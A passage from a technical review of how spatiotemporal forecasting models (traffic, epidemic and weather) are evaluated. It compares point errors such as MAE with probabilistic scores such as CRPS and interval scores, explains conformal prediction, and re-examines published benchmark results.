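TimeGrad is slow because it is a diffusion model, which produces each simulated future by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Chronos-2 outputs quantiles, as the second LSTM does, but took almost 2,000 times as long. Computing time therefore depends much more on the model's size and design than on whether it outputs quantiles. Besher and colleagues caution that the times for pretrained models depend on the workload and the software.

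Quantile outputs roughly doubled the training time here, from 84 seconds to 170. On the Belgian COVID-19 data, the quantile version trained faster than the point-only version, taking 29 seconds instead of 48. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little. Even a doubling would be modest compared with the extra computation researchers already accept to improve point accuracy. For example, VaryST takes the last 2,016 time steps as input, a full week of five-minute readings, while the usual traffic model takes 12.

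Running time matters more for the slower methods, because a benchmark requires thousands of forecasts. METR-LA has about 6,850 test windows. If every window took as long as the single forecast above, the quantile LSTM would need 39 minutes, TimeGrad 31 hours and Chronos-2 52 days. These figures only indicate the scale, because METR-LA is a smaller network with a shorter horizon, and forecasting many windows at once would save time. Long running times may help explain why comparisons of joint forecasts often use a few dozen test windows or fewer. Storing 100 simulated futures for all of METR-LA's windows, sensors and horizons would also take 1.7 billion numbers, compared with 17 million for point forecasts.

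Memory can also be a barrier. Conformal prediction can turn a point-only model into an interval forecaster by using the model's errors on data held back from training to set the width of the intervals. Besher and colleagues tried to test two versions of it on the 963 detectors, but both ran out of memory during training. Both ran without trouble on the 11 Belgian provinces. Computing requirements are therefore a fair objection to some methods on large networks, but not to reporting a few quantiles.

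### What a small lead in MAE is worth

Even as a ranking of point forecasts, the standard table is less reliable than its decimal places suggest. Martin and colleagues re-examined nine common datasets and compared the graph networks with stronger baselines, which were simple linear models. For traffic, they used a regression that forecasts each sensor from only its own last 12 readings, with a separate fit for every horizon. A second version adds a smooth daily curve to represent the time of day, which graph networks usually also receive as an input.

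The table gives the MAE averaged over all 12 steps, in miles per hour for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles for PEMS03 and PEMS08. BasicTS+ published the figures for DCRNN and D²STGNN, a graph network from 2022.

| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.10 | 2.25 | 21.60 | 22.42 |
| Linear regression with daily curve | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.08 | 17.90 |
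| LSTM | 3.38 | 1.73 | 16.40 | 16.85 |
| DCRNN | 3.03 | 1.59 | 15.54 | 15.23 |
| D²STGNN | 2.88 | 1.52 | 14.63 | 14.10 |

The graph networks keep a clear lead on traffic, with a remaining gap of 15% to 35% according to Martin and colleagues. But the daily curve alone cut the regression's MAE by 8% to 22% over the six traffic datasets, and the neural networks differ from one another by much less. On PEMS-BAY, the seven published models all lie between 1.52 and 1.60 mph, and DCRNN, the oldest, is within 5% of the best.

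Outside traffic forecasting, graph networks may not outperform simpler models. On the chickenpox data, a plain ARIMA model had the highest mean squared error of the models tested, at 0.827. Adding a yearly curve reduced its error to 0.728, below the best graph network's 0.779. The comparison is not quite fair, since only one of the graph networks received seasonal information. An LSTM that corrected the ARIMA forecasts had an even lower error of 0.713.

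The graph networks still did better than the ARIMA models on two other datasets. For daily visits to 1,068 Wikipedia pages, the best graph network scored 0.431 and the best ARIMA model 0.470. For bicycle deliveries in 15 areas, the best graph network had less than half the error of any ARIMA model, but that dataset covers only 36 weeks, so the models were tested on only about four weeks of data.

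Martin and colleagues looked for an explanation in simulated data, where they could control how the sensors behave:

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,y_i(t-1) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}\,y_j(t-p) + \text{noise}.$$

The reading at each of 50 sensors depends on that sensor's last reading, with strength *a*, and on other sensors' readings *p* steps earlier, with strengths *b*. The graph networks did worse as *a* varied more between sensors. ARIMA adapts to such differences because it fits every sensor separately, whereas a graph network usually applies much the same rule to all of them. When Martin and colleagues gave one of the weaker networks a few separate settings for each sensor, it moved to the top of the group.

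Input length can also change MAE by more than the gap between competing models. When Guo and colleagues extended the input of an existing model, iTransformer, from 12 past steps to 2,016, its MAE fell by 8% to 24% on four traffic datasets. VaryST, the model they propose, beats the strongest competitor on each of those datasets by 3% to 4%. Guo and colleagues gave several competitors the longer history, so their comparison is fairer than many. A paper that gives its own model a longer history but leaves its baselines at 12 steps could easily report a lead as large as VaryST's without having a better model.

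Small gaps in MAE can matter. Part of every error comes from chance events that no model can foresee, and nobody knows how large that part is on real roads. If chance accounts for 90% of the MAE, a 3% lower MAE removes 30% of the avoidable error. A gap of a few percent could therefore mean that one model really does forecast better, or only that one team tuned its baselines less carefully.

Scoring distributions can help separate such models, because two models with almost the same MAE may assign very different probabilities to a traffic jam. It won't fix a careless comparison, since a regression without time of day as an input will also have a poor CRPS. Martin and colleagues scored only the point forecasts of their ARIMA models, although each model also implies a full distribution. Their audit therefore doesn't show whether the graph networks' lead on traffic, or ARIMA's lead on chickenpox,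 would grow or shrink under the CRPS.

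## Experimental design: how to compare point-only models with probabilistic ones

An ARIMA model implies a distribution for every forecast, but DCRNN outputs only a number. To compare the two on CRPS, researchers must first decide what distribution, if any, to give DCRNN. *Measuring the Confidence of Traffic Forecasting Models* (Laña, Olabarrieta and Del Ser, 2022) points out that most trained machine-learning models always give the same output for the same input, so estimating how much the outcome could vary requires an added technique. Several such techniques exist, and the choice among them can change which model scores better.

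| Treatment | Extra work | Keeps the original forecast | What the spread represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | none | yes | nothing |
| Past errors | forecasts on held-out data | as the centre, unless the errors are biased | typical errors in similar conditions |
| Conformal prediction | forecasts on held-out data | yes, in the standard version | the same, with guaranteed coverage under one assumption |
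| New output layer | retraining | usually not | uncertainty learned from the current inputs |
| Dropout or several copies | repeated forecasts or repeated training | approximately | mainly disagreement between models |

### Ways to add a spread

With no spread, the CRPS of a forecast is simply its absolute error.

A researcher can turn a point forecast into an ensemble by running the trained model on data it has not seen, subtracting each forecast from the outcome, and adding the resulting errors to new forecasts. If past errors at a sensor were −20, −3, 0, 1 and 2 mph, a forecast of 54 mph becomes an ensemble of 34, 51, 54, 55 and 56 mph. The errors should come from conditions similar to those of the new forecast. Besher and colleagues describe a solar forecasting method that groups past errors by factors that affect their size and draws only from the matching group. Perez-Diaz and colleagues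 suggest grouping by time of day, day of the week or horizon.

Traffic errors are naturally grouped by sensor, horizon and hour, but this would give METR-LA 207 × 12 × 24 = 59,616 groups. The usual 10% validation set lasts about 12 days, so each group would contain at most about 144 errors. The lower end of a 90% interval would then depend on roughly the seven most negative errors, which could all come from a single traffic jam. Broader groups, such as weekday rush hours, have more data but hide differences between hours.

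A new output layer can make the spread respond to current traffic, for example by widening it when cars upstream start to slow. The network then outputs several quantiles for each sensor and horizon, or the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, though that distribution is a poor fit for a road that either flows or jams. Retraining the whole network produces a different model, whose median may be more or less accurate than the original forecast. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the original network and training only the added outputs.

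Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If it stays on during forecasting, repeated runs give different forecasts. Training several copies from different random starting weights has a similar effect, but each copy requires more computation. Both methods mainly measure uncertainty about the model and leave out chance events that no model can predict. If forecasts vary across copies with a standard deviation of 3 mph, and chance events add variation with a standard deviation of 10 mph, a 90% interval based only on the variation across copies would contain about 36% of outcomes. An older survey cited by Laña and colleagues found that most traffic papers with confidence intervals had based them on how much forecasts varied across repeated experiments, which has the same weakness. One remedy is to have each copy output a distribution and then pool the distributions.

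### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also starts from past errors, but chooses the width of the interval so as to guarantee its coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training set, a calibration set and a test set.
2. Train the model on the training set alone.
3. Forecast the *n* cases in the calibration set and record each absolute error.
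4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, let *q* be the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Give every new forecast *ŷ* the interval from *ŷ* − *q* to *ŷ* + *q*.

Suppose the nine calibration errors at a sensor are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 18 mph. For an 80% interval, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so *q* is the eighth error, 7, and a forecast of 54 mph gets the interval 47 to 61. For a 90% interval, *q* is 18 and the interval is 36 to 72. A 95% interval would need the tenth error, which doesn't exist. That level needs at least 19 calibration errors.

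The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine old ones, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a bad model gets wider intervals.

The guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Besher and colleagues stress that it doesn't extend to particular conditions, or to several horizons or places at once. Without grouping, the interval at 3 a.m. is as wide as the one at 5 p.m. It is also symmetric, although traffic that normally flows freely can slow down far more than it can speed up. Calculating the two ends separately from signed errors removes this symmetry. Conformalized quantile regression also lets the width vary with conditions. It starts from a model's own lower and upper quantiles and moves both outward or inward by an amount set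 on the calibration data.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues object that conformal methods guarantee coverage but not the probability of an event, such as a jam. Repeating the signed-error version at many levels gives a set of quantiles, which the WIS can score. But the probabilities they imply are right only on average over conditions like those in the calibration set, and could be badly wrong on a particular evening.

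### When past errors don't resemble future ones

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. Traffic data break this assumption because errors come in runs. A jam that causes a 20 mph error at 5:30 will probably cause another at 5:35. *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks* (Auer, Gauch and colleagues, 2023) names this dependence as the main difficulty in applying conformal prediction to time series. Conditions can also change between calibration and testing, such as when schools close or roadworks begin.

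Epidemics are a harder case because forecast errors grow with the number of infections. Intervals of ±20 cases, calibrated in a quiet summer, would miss most outcomes in a winter wave that raises a province's weekly cases from 50 to 1,000.

Two methods from 2025, both called STACI, approach the problem differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks*, designed theirs for rivers and roads with a fixed direction of flow. It replaces the absolute error with one score for the whole network,

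$$s = \varepsilon^\top\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma_n^{-1} + \lambda\,\hat\Sigma_G^{-1}\right]\varepsilon,$$

where ε lists the errors at all sensors at one time. The matrix Σ̂ₙ contains the covariances of past errors. Σ̂_G contains covariances derived from the network: they fade with distance downstream and are zero between sensors that no flow connects. The weight λ sets how much the method relies on each. Errors that form an unusual pattern across the network get a high score. The result is a single region for all sensors together, so it isn't directly comparable with separate intervals for each sensor.

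To follow changes over time, Zhang and colleagues adjust the error level after every outcome, using an existing technique called adaptive conformal inference:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.091, which widens the next region. A hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%. For forecasts an hour ahead, each adjustment comes an hour after the forecast, because the outcome isn't known until then.

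*STACI* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that errors close together in space and time are roughly exchangeable. For each target, it calibrates on the nearest observations and divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation. It is designed to fill gaps in data, where observations can lie on all sides of the target. A forecaster has only past observations, and for a 60-minute forecast even the latest is an hour before the target.

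Cini, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series*, instead forecast the errors. Their method, CoRel, trains a graph network on the errors that any point-only model makes on calibration data. The network learns which sensors are related and predicts quantiles of each sensor's next error from recent errors at that sensor and related ones. Adding these quantiles to the point forecast gives an interval. CoRel gives up the exact coverage guarantee. Its coverage can fall short by as much as the learned error distribution differs from the true one, which is unknown for real roads.

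On METR-LA, Cini and colleagues applied split conformal prediction and CoRel to a simple STGNN. Their 90% intervals fell 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points short of the target coverage, respectively, but CoRel's interval score was 26.9, against 36.8 for split conformal prediction. Broken exchangeability did little harm to average coverage here. The bigger problem with split conformal prediction was that its interval widths didn't respond to current traffic.

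The conversion also changed the ranking of the point-only models. With split conformal prediction, the STGNN had a better interval score (36.8) than a recurrent network (40.2) and a transformer (40.3). With CoRel, its score was the worst of the three (26.9, against 25.6 and 25.3). CoRel probably gave the other two models information from related sensors that the STGNN already used. A score obtained with a sophisticated conversion therefore measures the model and the conversion together, and may be a poor measure of the model alone.

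### Does a point forecast deserve a CRPS?

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests pretrained models on data published after the models join it. It treats a point forecast as a "degenerate predictive distribution", one with no spread, so that the same code can score every model. Perez-Diaz and colleagues, however, call it "meaningless" to apply probabilistic metrics to point forecasts that have no uncertainty estimate of their own.

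Comparing a point-only model with a probabilistic one on CRPS can be meaningful. The CRPS of a point forecast equals its absolute error, which is a fair measure for a user who takes the forecast at face value. If the point-only model wins even with no spread, the result is convincing, since adding a well-chosen spread would only improve that model's score.

If the point-only model scores worse, the result is much harder to interpret. When errors follow a normal distribution, a point forecast has a CRPS 41% higher than the same forecast with the correct spread. A probabilistic model with the correct spread could therefore have a 41% higher MAE and still tie on CRPS. Even a stated standard deviation up to 2.8 times the true one gives a better CRPS than no spread at all. The gap is larger under the interval score, where a point forecast scores 2.3 times the best possible value at the 80% level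 and 3.9 times at the 90% level.

Shared code doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. The appendix of *LiveHouse-TS* describes a different treatment, which builds distributions for point-only models from past errors or repeated runs, so readers can't tell which treatment produced a given score. The scores for two groups of models are also most likely on different scales. On Bitcoin prices, Chronos-2 has a lower RMSE than Moirai-2.0 (484 against 569) but a CRPS 14 times as high (0.112 against 0.008), and similar gaps separate the same groups on other datasets. Missing spread can't explain this, since both models output quantiles.

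Weather researchers have also proposed converting every point forecast to a distribution by the same automatic method. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) does this to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones. The method, EasyUQ, uses pairs of forecasts and outcomes to estimate a distribution for each forecast value, requiring higher forecasts to give higher distributions. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) fits EasyUQ separately for each weather variable, grid point and horizon, using 702 pairs each time. The CRPS of the resulting distributions is called the potential CRPS. Adding 10 mph to every wind speed forecast would not change it, so it measures the information in a forecast rather than its accuracy as issued.

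An example shows how much the treatment matters. On the road where traffic moves at 60 mph or jams at 20, suppose the risk of a jam is 5% on half of all evenings and 45% on the other half. Two forecasters know each evening's risk. One publishes the median, which is 60 every evening, and the other publishes the mean, which is 58 or 42. With plenty of data, their expected CRPS values are:

| Treatment | Forecaster who publishes medians | Forecaster who publishes means |
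|---|---|---|
| No spread | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Past errors from all evenings | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| EasyUQ | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The medians score better than the means under the first two treatments, but the means score better under EasyUQ, where they reach the best score possible on this road. EasyUQ can recover the risk from the means because they differ between the two kinds of evening. The medians are always 60, so no conversion can recover the risk from them. A network trained on squared error may therefore score better under EasyUQ than one trained on absolute error, even if both have learned the same things about traffic.

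A benchmark should score each point-only model at least twice, once on the forecast as issued, with no spread, and once after converting the forecast to a distribution by a simple method that is the same for all of them. The weather comparisons fit EasyUQ to the evaluation data. This is reasonable when every model gets the same advantage, but unfair to a probabilistic model that had to issue its distributions in advance. When a comparison includes both kinds of model, the conversion has to be fitted to earlier data.

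### A protocol for re-scoring a traffic benchmark

For METR-LA, researchers could train on the first 60% of the data, choose settings on the next 10%, calibrate on another 10% and test on the usual final 20%. Separate calibration data are necessary because a model's errors tend to be smaller on the data used to choose its settings than on new data. Cini and colleagues set aside 40% for calibration, but their method, CoRel, trains a neural network on those data. A two-hour gap between the sets would prevent any window from overlapping two of them.

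Every model, including those that already output distributions, should have access to the same calibration days. Otherwise the point-only models would benefit from more recent data. Researchers can recalibrate the probabilistic models with conformalized quantile regression and report their scores before and after. If one method may update during the test, as adaptive conformal inference does, the others should be allowed to as well.

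The shared method for converting point forecasts to distributions could use signed errors grouped by sensor, horizon and a few broad periods, such as weekday rush hours. All models would then supply quantiles at the same 19 levels, from 5% to 95%. The comparison also needs a simple baseline, such as the distribution of past speeds at each sensor for that time of the week, because a network that can't beat it on CRPS adds little.

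Missing readings must be left out of calibration as well as training and testing. If 6% of readings were missing and were kept in the calibration data as zeros, the lower end of a typical 90% interval would fall to around 0 mph. All models should use the same mask, and the results should include the number of readings that remain.

Scores should be reported separately for forecasts 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead, and for congested and free traffic. As with coverage, the groups must depend only on what was known when the forecast was made. One option is three groups: forecasts made when the latest reading is already below 40 mph, those made in free traffic shortly before the sensor's usual rush hour, and the rest. The group before rush hour is probably the most informative, because the model has to predict whether a jam will form.

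Finally, a difference in scores needs a significance test that allows for correlated errors. For each test window *t*, let *dₜ* be the difference between two models' scores, averaged over all sensors. Averaging first prevents the test from treating 207 sensors in the same jam as 207 independent results. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test for such differences in 1995. A common version divides their mean by a standard error that includes correlations over time:

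$$z = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\gamma_k\right)}}.$$

*T* is the number of windows, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart. The cut-off *K* should cover at least several hours. If neighbouring windows had a correlation of 0.98 that decayed geometrically with distance, METR-LA's 6,850 test windows would contain about as much information as 69 independent ones. A test that ignored this correlation would understate the standard error by a factor of about ten.

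A block bootstrap is a simpler alternative. It resamples whole days with replacement, keeping all sensors together, and recalculates the average difference thousands of times. METR-LA has only 24 test days, so small leads will often be inconclusive. If one model's CRPS is 0.03 mph lower on average and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 mph, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07 mph.

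Neither test accounts for random variation between training runs, so researchers should also train each network several times. A table of ten models contains 45 pairs, and even if all ten models were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. To reduce the risk of reporting a chance difference as a real one, researchers can name the main comparison before testing or use a stricter threshold for the full table.

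## Experiments that score the same models both ways

The studies below each score the same models by both point errors and probabilistic scores, though none meets every condition of that protocol. Their tables show how closely a ranking by MAE agrees with a ranking by probabilistic scores.

### One day of traffic at 963 detectors

Besher and colleagues tested the widest range of methods. The table below gives their results on the Bay Area occupancy data for the seven of 13 models with the lowest MAE. An MAE of 0.01 is one percentage point of occupancy. The interval scores appear to be for 95% intervals, the level the survey plots.

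| Model | MAE | CRPS | Interval score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, intervals from past errors | 0.0103 | 0.0099 | 0.158 | 97.0% |
| LSTM, bootstrap ensemble | 0.0103 | 0.0088 | 0.155 | 95.5% |
| MVEN (simulated futures) | 0.0103 | 0.0082 | 0.131 | 94.8% |
| LSTM, dropout | 0.0107 | 0.0085 | 0.153 | 91.1% |
| LSTM, quantile outputs | 0.0108 | 0.0077 | 0.097 | 92.8% |
| TimeGrad | 0.0119 | 0.0090 | 0.117 | 94.6% |
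| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.0134 | 0.0098 | 0.132 | 92.3% |

The LSTM with intervals from past errors has an MAE about 5% lower than the LSTM with quantile outputs, but the quantile version has a 22% lower CRPS and a 39% lower interval score. This is probably because the first model's intervals are as wide at midnight as in rush hour, while the quantile version can adjust its widths. Coverage doesn't explain the gap, since both models are about two percentage points off the 95% target, in opposite directions. The fixed spread also improved the CRPS only slightly over the point forecast alone, which would score 0.0103.

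The first two rows come from identical point forecasts, so MAE can't separate them. The bootstrap ensemble nevertheless has an 11% lower CRPS.

To measure agreement over a whole table, rank the models by each score and let *d* be the difference between a model's two ranks. For *n* models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Over all 13 models, the squared differences between the MAE and CRPS ranks add up to 54, so ρ is 1 − 324/2,184 = 0.85. Between MAE and the interval score they add up to 98, which gives 0.73. (Tied models share their average rank, which barely affects the result.)

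These fairly high values depend on the six weaker models, which have MAEs of 0.0196 or more and score badly on almost every metric. Among the seven models in the table, the correlation with MAE is only about 0.1 for CRPS and about −0.5 for the interval score. Correlations usually fall when the models are more alike, but similar models are the ones readers need a results table to distinguish.

The experiment has serious limits. Besher and colleagues trained each model once, with its software's default settings, and forecast only the final 24 hours. All 23,112 test readings come from that one day, and testing on another day, such as one with an accident, could have changed the models' ranking. The researchers describe their results as illustrative.

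### Thirty days of COVID-19 in Belgium

The Belgian test has the same design, with 16 models and one forecast of the last 30 days of cases in 11 provinces. Numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Model | MAE | CRPS | Interval score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCEN (graph network, simulated futures) | 55.2 (1) | 42.2 (1) | 563 (3) | 86% |
| Chronos-2 | 61.4 (2) | 44.3 (2) | 447 (1) | 98% |
| DeepAR | 65.0 (3) | 48.3 (3) | 489 (2) | 82% |
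| Transformer-MAF | 66.6 (4) | 55.3 (8) | 1,230 (12) | 60% |
| LSTM, intervals from past errors | 97.0 (9.5) | 71.9 (10) | 677 (8) | 99% |
| LSTM, quantile outputs | 115.6 (12) | 84.7 (12) | 665 (6) | 97% |
| GpGp (a Gaussian process) | 118.5 (13) | 499.1 (16) | 7,381 (16) | 100% |

The same three models perform best on MAE, CRPS and interval score, and their order is the same by MAE and CRPS. Across all 16 models, the rank correlation with MAE is 0.94 for CRPS and 0.81 for the interval score.

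Transformer-MAF's rank changes most between the point and probabilistic scores. It is a normalising flow, a network that reshapes simple random noise into a complicated distribution. Its point forecasts are good, ranking fourth on MAE, but its intervals missed about 132 of the 330 outcomes. The LSTM with quantile outputs has a 74% higher MAE but about half the interval score (lower is better). A health authority that planned for the upper end of Transformer-MAF's range could have underprepared repeatedly.

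GpGp has the opposite fault. Its intervals were so wide that they contained every outcome. Its CRPS is four times its MAE, so users would have been better off with its point forecasts alone.

Conformal prediction did badly here as well. The conformal LSTM's intervals also covered every observation, but its interval score was 2,741, four times that of the LSTM with simpler intervals. Its MAE was 24% higher, perhaps because it used the last 90 days before the test for calibration instead of training. In an epidemic, the most recent data are the most useful for training.

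Which model looks better also depends on how results are combined across provinces. GCEN has the lowest average CRPS, but Chronos-2 has the better average rank when the models are ranked separately in each province. Besher and colleagues point out that a few unusual places can determine an average. A national planner might still prefer GCEN if its advantage is in the provinces with the most cases.

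A third dataset in the survey, a single series of monthly airline passenger numbers, shows that a model with a low MAE can have a poor CRPS. K2VAE, a generative network, had the lowest MAE of 13 models (18.0) but came 11th on CRPS (46.2). Its predictive distribution, like GpGp's, covered every outcome but was far too wide. The LSTM with quantile outputs had the best CRPS on traffic and the worst here, so its success on one day of traffic is weak evidence for quantile outputs in general.

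### Why interval scores change the order more than CRPS does

The CRPS averages the pinball loss over all quantile levels. For a correct normal forecast, the levels between 25% and 75% supply 66% of the expected CRPS, while those below 5% and above 95% together supply only 2%. Most of the score therefore comes from the middle of the distribution, where a model with accurate point forecasts usually does well.

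A 95% interval score uses only the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and each unit by which an outcome falls outside that interval adds 40 to the score. The overconfident traffic model described earlier, whose predicted standard deviation was half the true value, had a CRPS only 8% above the best possible value, but its 95% interval score would be 90% above the best possible.

Transformer-MAF probably had a similar fault. But a spread many times too large also affects the middle of the distribution, which is why GpGp and K2VAE did badly on CRPS too.

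### RIPCN: three models with the same forecaster

In *RIPCN*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated their training runs and tested on whole periods instead of a single day. They compared ten probabilistic models on three Californian traffic datasets, with 170 to 358 sensors each, and on hourly traffic from 323 sensors in Seattle. Their model, RIPCN, starts from a point forecast and predicts the main patterns of correlated errors across roads and times. Like Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), they scored 95% intervals.

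These are the results for PEMS08, the dataset where the two rankings differ most:

| Model | MAE | CRPS | Interval score | Rank by MAE | Rank by interval score | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPCN | 15.14 | 0.0565 | 207 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SDER | 16.46 | 0.0810 | 404 | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| DER | 16.66 | 0.0743 | 339 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| DiffSTG | 17.74 | 0.0607 | 216 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| MC Dropout | 17.83 | 0.0647 | 307 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
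| CSDI | 19.61 | 0.0668 | 220 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| PriSTI | 20.37 | 0.0692 | 259 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| STGNF | 20.82 | 0.0644 | 222 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Latent ODE | 26.08 | 0.1129 | 364 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepAR | 27.03 | 0.1171 | 262 | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 142, so the rank correlation is 1 − 852/990 = 0.14. SDER has the second-lowest MAE and the worst interval score. The MAE and RMSE rankings have a correlation of 0.99, so adding an RMSE column would not have revealed SDER's poor interval score.

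Interval scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 20. SDER's score is almost 200 higher than RIPCN's, a difference too large to be chance. RIPCN's lead of 9 over DiffSTG is much less certain.

DER and SDER are losses that train a network to output the parameters of a distribution. Lv and colleagues applied both to PDFormer, an existing point-only traffic model that also supplies RIPCN's starting forecasts. RIPCN and the two PDFormer versions have the three lowest MAEs on all four datasets. Their low MAEs are probably due in large part to PDFormer, while the large differences in CRPS and interval score come from the uncertainty methods added to it.

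DER and SDER may have been at a small disadvantage because Lv and colleagues computed their scores from 50 draws from each distribution. The lower end of a 95% interval therefore depended on the two or three lowest draws. That makes the interval score noisy, but it can't easily explain the poor CRPS.

The table has no point-only models, but a rough calculation shows where some would have ranked. *When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, divides the CRPS by the average size of the data values, and the scores above suggest the same scaling. PEMS08 has an average flow of 229 vehicles, so SDER's CRPS of 0.0810 corresponds to about 18.5 vehicles, more than its MAE of 16.5. By the same calculation, SDER's distributions scored worse than its point forecasts on all four datasets.

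DCRNN and D²STGNN, two of the point-only graph networks in the audit by Martin and colleagues, had MAEs of 15.23 and 14.10 on PEMS08. With no spread and an average flow of 229, their CRPS would be about 0.067 and 0.062. Added to the table one at a time, DCRNN would rank fifth of eleven and D²STGNN third. A spread that lowered D²STGNN's CRPS by just over 8% would bring it level with RIPCN. These rankings are approximate because the MAEs come from separate experiments and the average flow in the test period may not be exactly 229. Still, the calculation suggests that a good point-only model with even a crude spread would be competitive with most of the probabilistic models in the table.

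### CoST: accurate forecasts with poor intervals

Sheng and colleagues designed CoST in a similar way. STID, a network that makes only point forecasts, predicts the mean, and a diffusion model then generates possible errors around it. They compared CoST with six other generative models on seven urban datasets: taxi trips, bike trips, mobile-phone traffic in two cities, crowd movements in two others, and Los Angeles traffic speeds. Each model produced 50 simulated futures of 12 steps. One competitor works only on grids, so it is missing from the comparison on three of the datasets.

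One of those competitors, NPDiff, is an earlier model by members of the same team. It ranks lower on the interval score than on MAE on all six datasets with both measures:

| Dataset | Models | NPDiff's rank by MAE | By CRPS | By 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike trips, Washington | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Taxi trips, Beijing | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mobile traffic, Shanghai | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
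| Mobile traffic, Nanjing | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Crowds, Beijing | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Crowds, Baltimore | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The models rank similarly by CRPS and MAE, as the theory suggests. The coverage error that Sheng and colleagues use points to the cause. On five of the six datasets, the share of outcomes in each of NPDiff's ten equally probable ranges was off by an average of 11 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 to 4 points for CoST.

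The two point measures also disagree on the bike data, where TimeGrad has the lowest RMSE but the second-highest MAE. Sparse data could explain this, since the average cell had fewer than one trip per half hour, and the mean and median can be far apart in such data. But TimeGrad's RMSE is only 1.3 times its MAE, compared with 2.9 to 5.2 times for the other models. A difference in how the errors were averaged could also produce that gap.

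CRPS and the interval score diverge most clearly in a longer forecast of Los Angeles traffic speeds, 64 five-minute steps ahead. CoST's MAE was 5.98 mph and CSDI's was 11.3, but CSDI had the best interval score of six models, 59.2 against 65.3 for CoST. Across the six models, the rank correlation with MAE was 0.94 for CRPS and 0.37 for the interval score. CSDI's coverage error, however, was more than twice CoST's. The dataset covers only one week, so the test period is less than a day and a half.

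CoST's ranking also depends on the score. On the seven short-term tests, it comes first three times by CRPS, six times by interval score and seven times, with one tie, by coverage error. The case for CoST would have been much weaker with CRPS alone, but Sheng and colleagues had a sound reason to add the other two measures, because a model can score well on CRPS despite poor coverage.

The main tables in this comparison and the one for RIPCN have no row for the point-only network inside the proposed model. A row for STID or PDFormer, with its MAE also entered as its CRPS, would show what the added uncertainty method contributes.

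### REMIND: point-only rivals in a separate table

*When to Trust Memory* tests forecasts under changing conditions. Its model, REMIND, looks up similar situations in past data and relies on them less when the match is poor or their outcomes varied. Lv and colleagues compared it with eight other probabilistic models on daily river flow at seven sites, traffic flow at 581 sensors over seven years, and wind speed at 103 sites. They averaged the results over three training runs.

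REMIND comes first in every column of the main table, and the rankings mostly agree. On traffic, the rank correlation between MAE and CRPS is 0.98, since only the last two models swap places. The correlation is 0.78 on rivers and 0.75 on wind.

The paper reports neither interval scores nor coverage. Its second probabilistic measure is the energy score, which agrees with MAE about as well as CRPS does, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.80. The energy score is meant for joint distributions, but REMIND's formula treats each place and time as independent given the past readings, so it includes no correlations between errors at different sensors. REMIND could still rank first because the energy score is so insensitive to missing correlations. An interval score for total traffic or total wind power would be a harder test.

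Lv and colleagues also tested four point-only methods designed for changing conditions. They compared these by MAE, RMSE and MAPE alone, because the methods "do not model predictive uncertainty". On each dataset, the competitor with the lowest MAE was one of these four:

| Dataset | REMIND's MAE | Best point-only method | Best other probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 8.73 | 8.85 (STONE) | 8.93 (DiffSTG) |
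| Traffic flow | 16.63 | 16.60 (STRAP) | 17.91 (STMPN) |
| Wind speed | 1.72 | 1.76 (ShifTS) | 1.93 (STGNF) |

The CRPS comparison therefore leaves out the models closest to REMIND in accuracy. Lv and colleagues could have included them with almost no extra work by using their absolute errors as CRPS values.

One of the paper's tests shows that CRPS can change while MAE hardly does. REMIND outputs a mixture of several normal distributions. Without the mixture, its MAE on wind speed rose by 1%, from 1.72 to 1.74, but its CRPS rose by 14% and its energy score by 16%. On river flow, MAE again rose by 1%, while CRPS rose by 8%. A researcher who judged the mixture by MAE alone might well have removed it as unnecessary.

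### How often the best model changes

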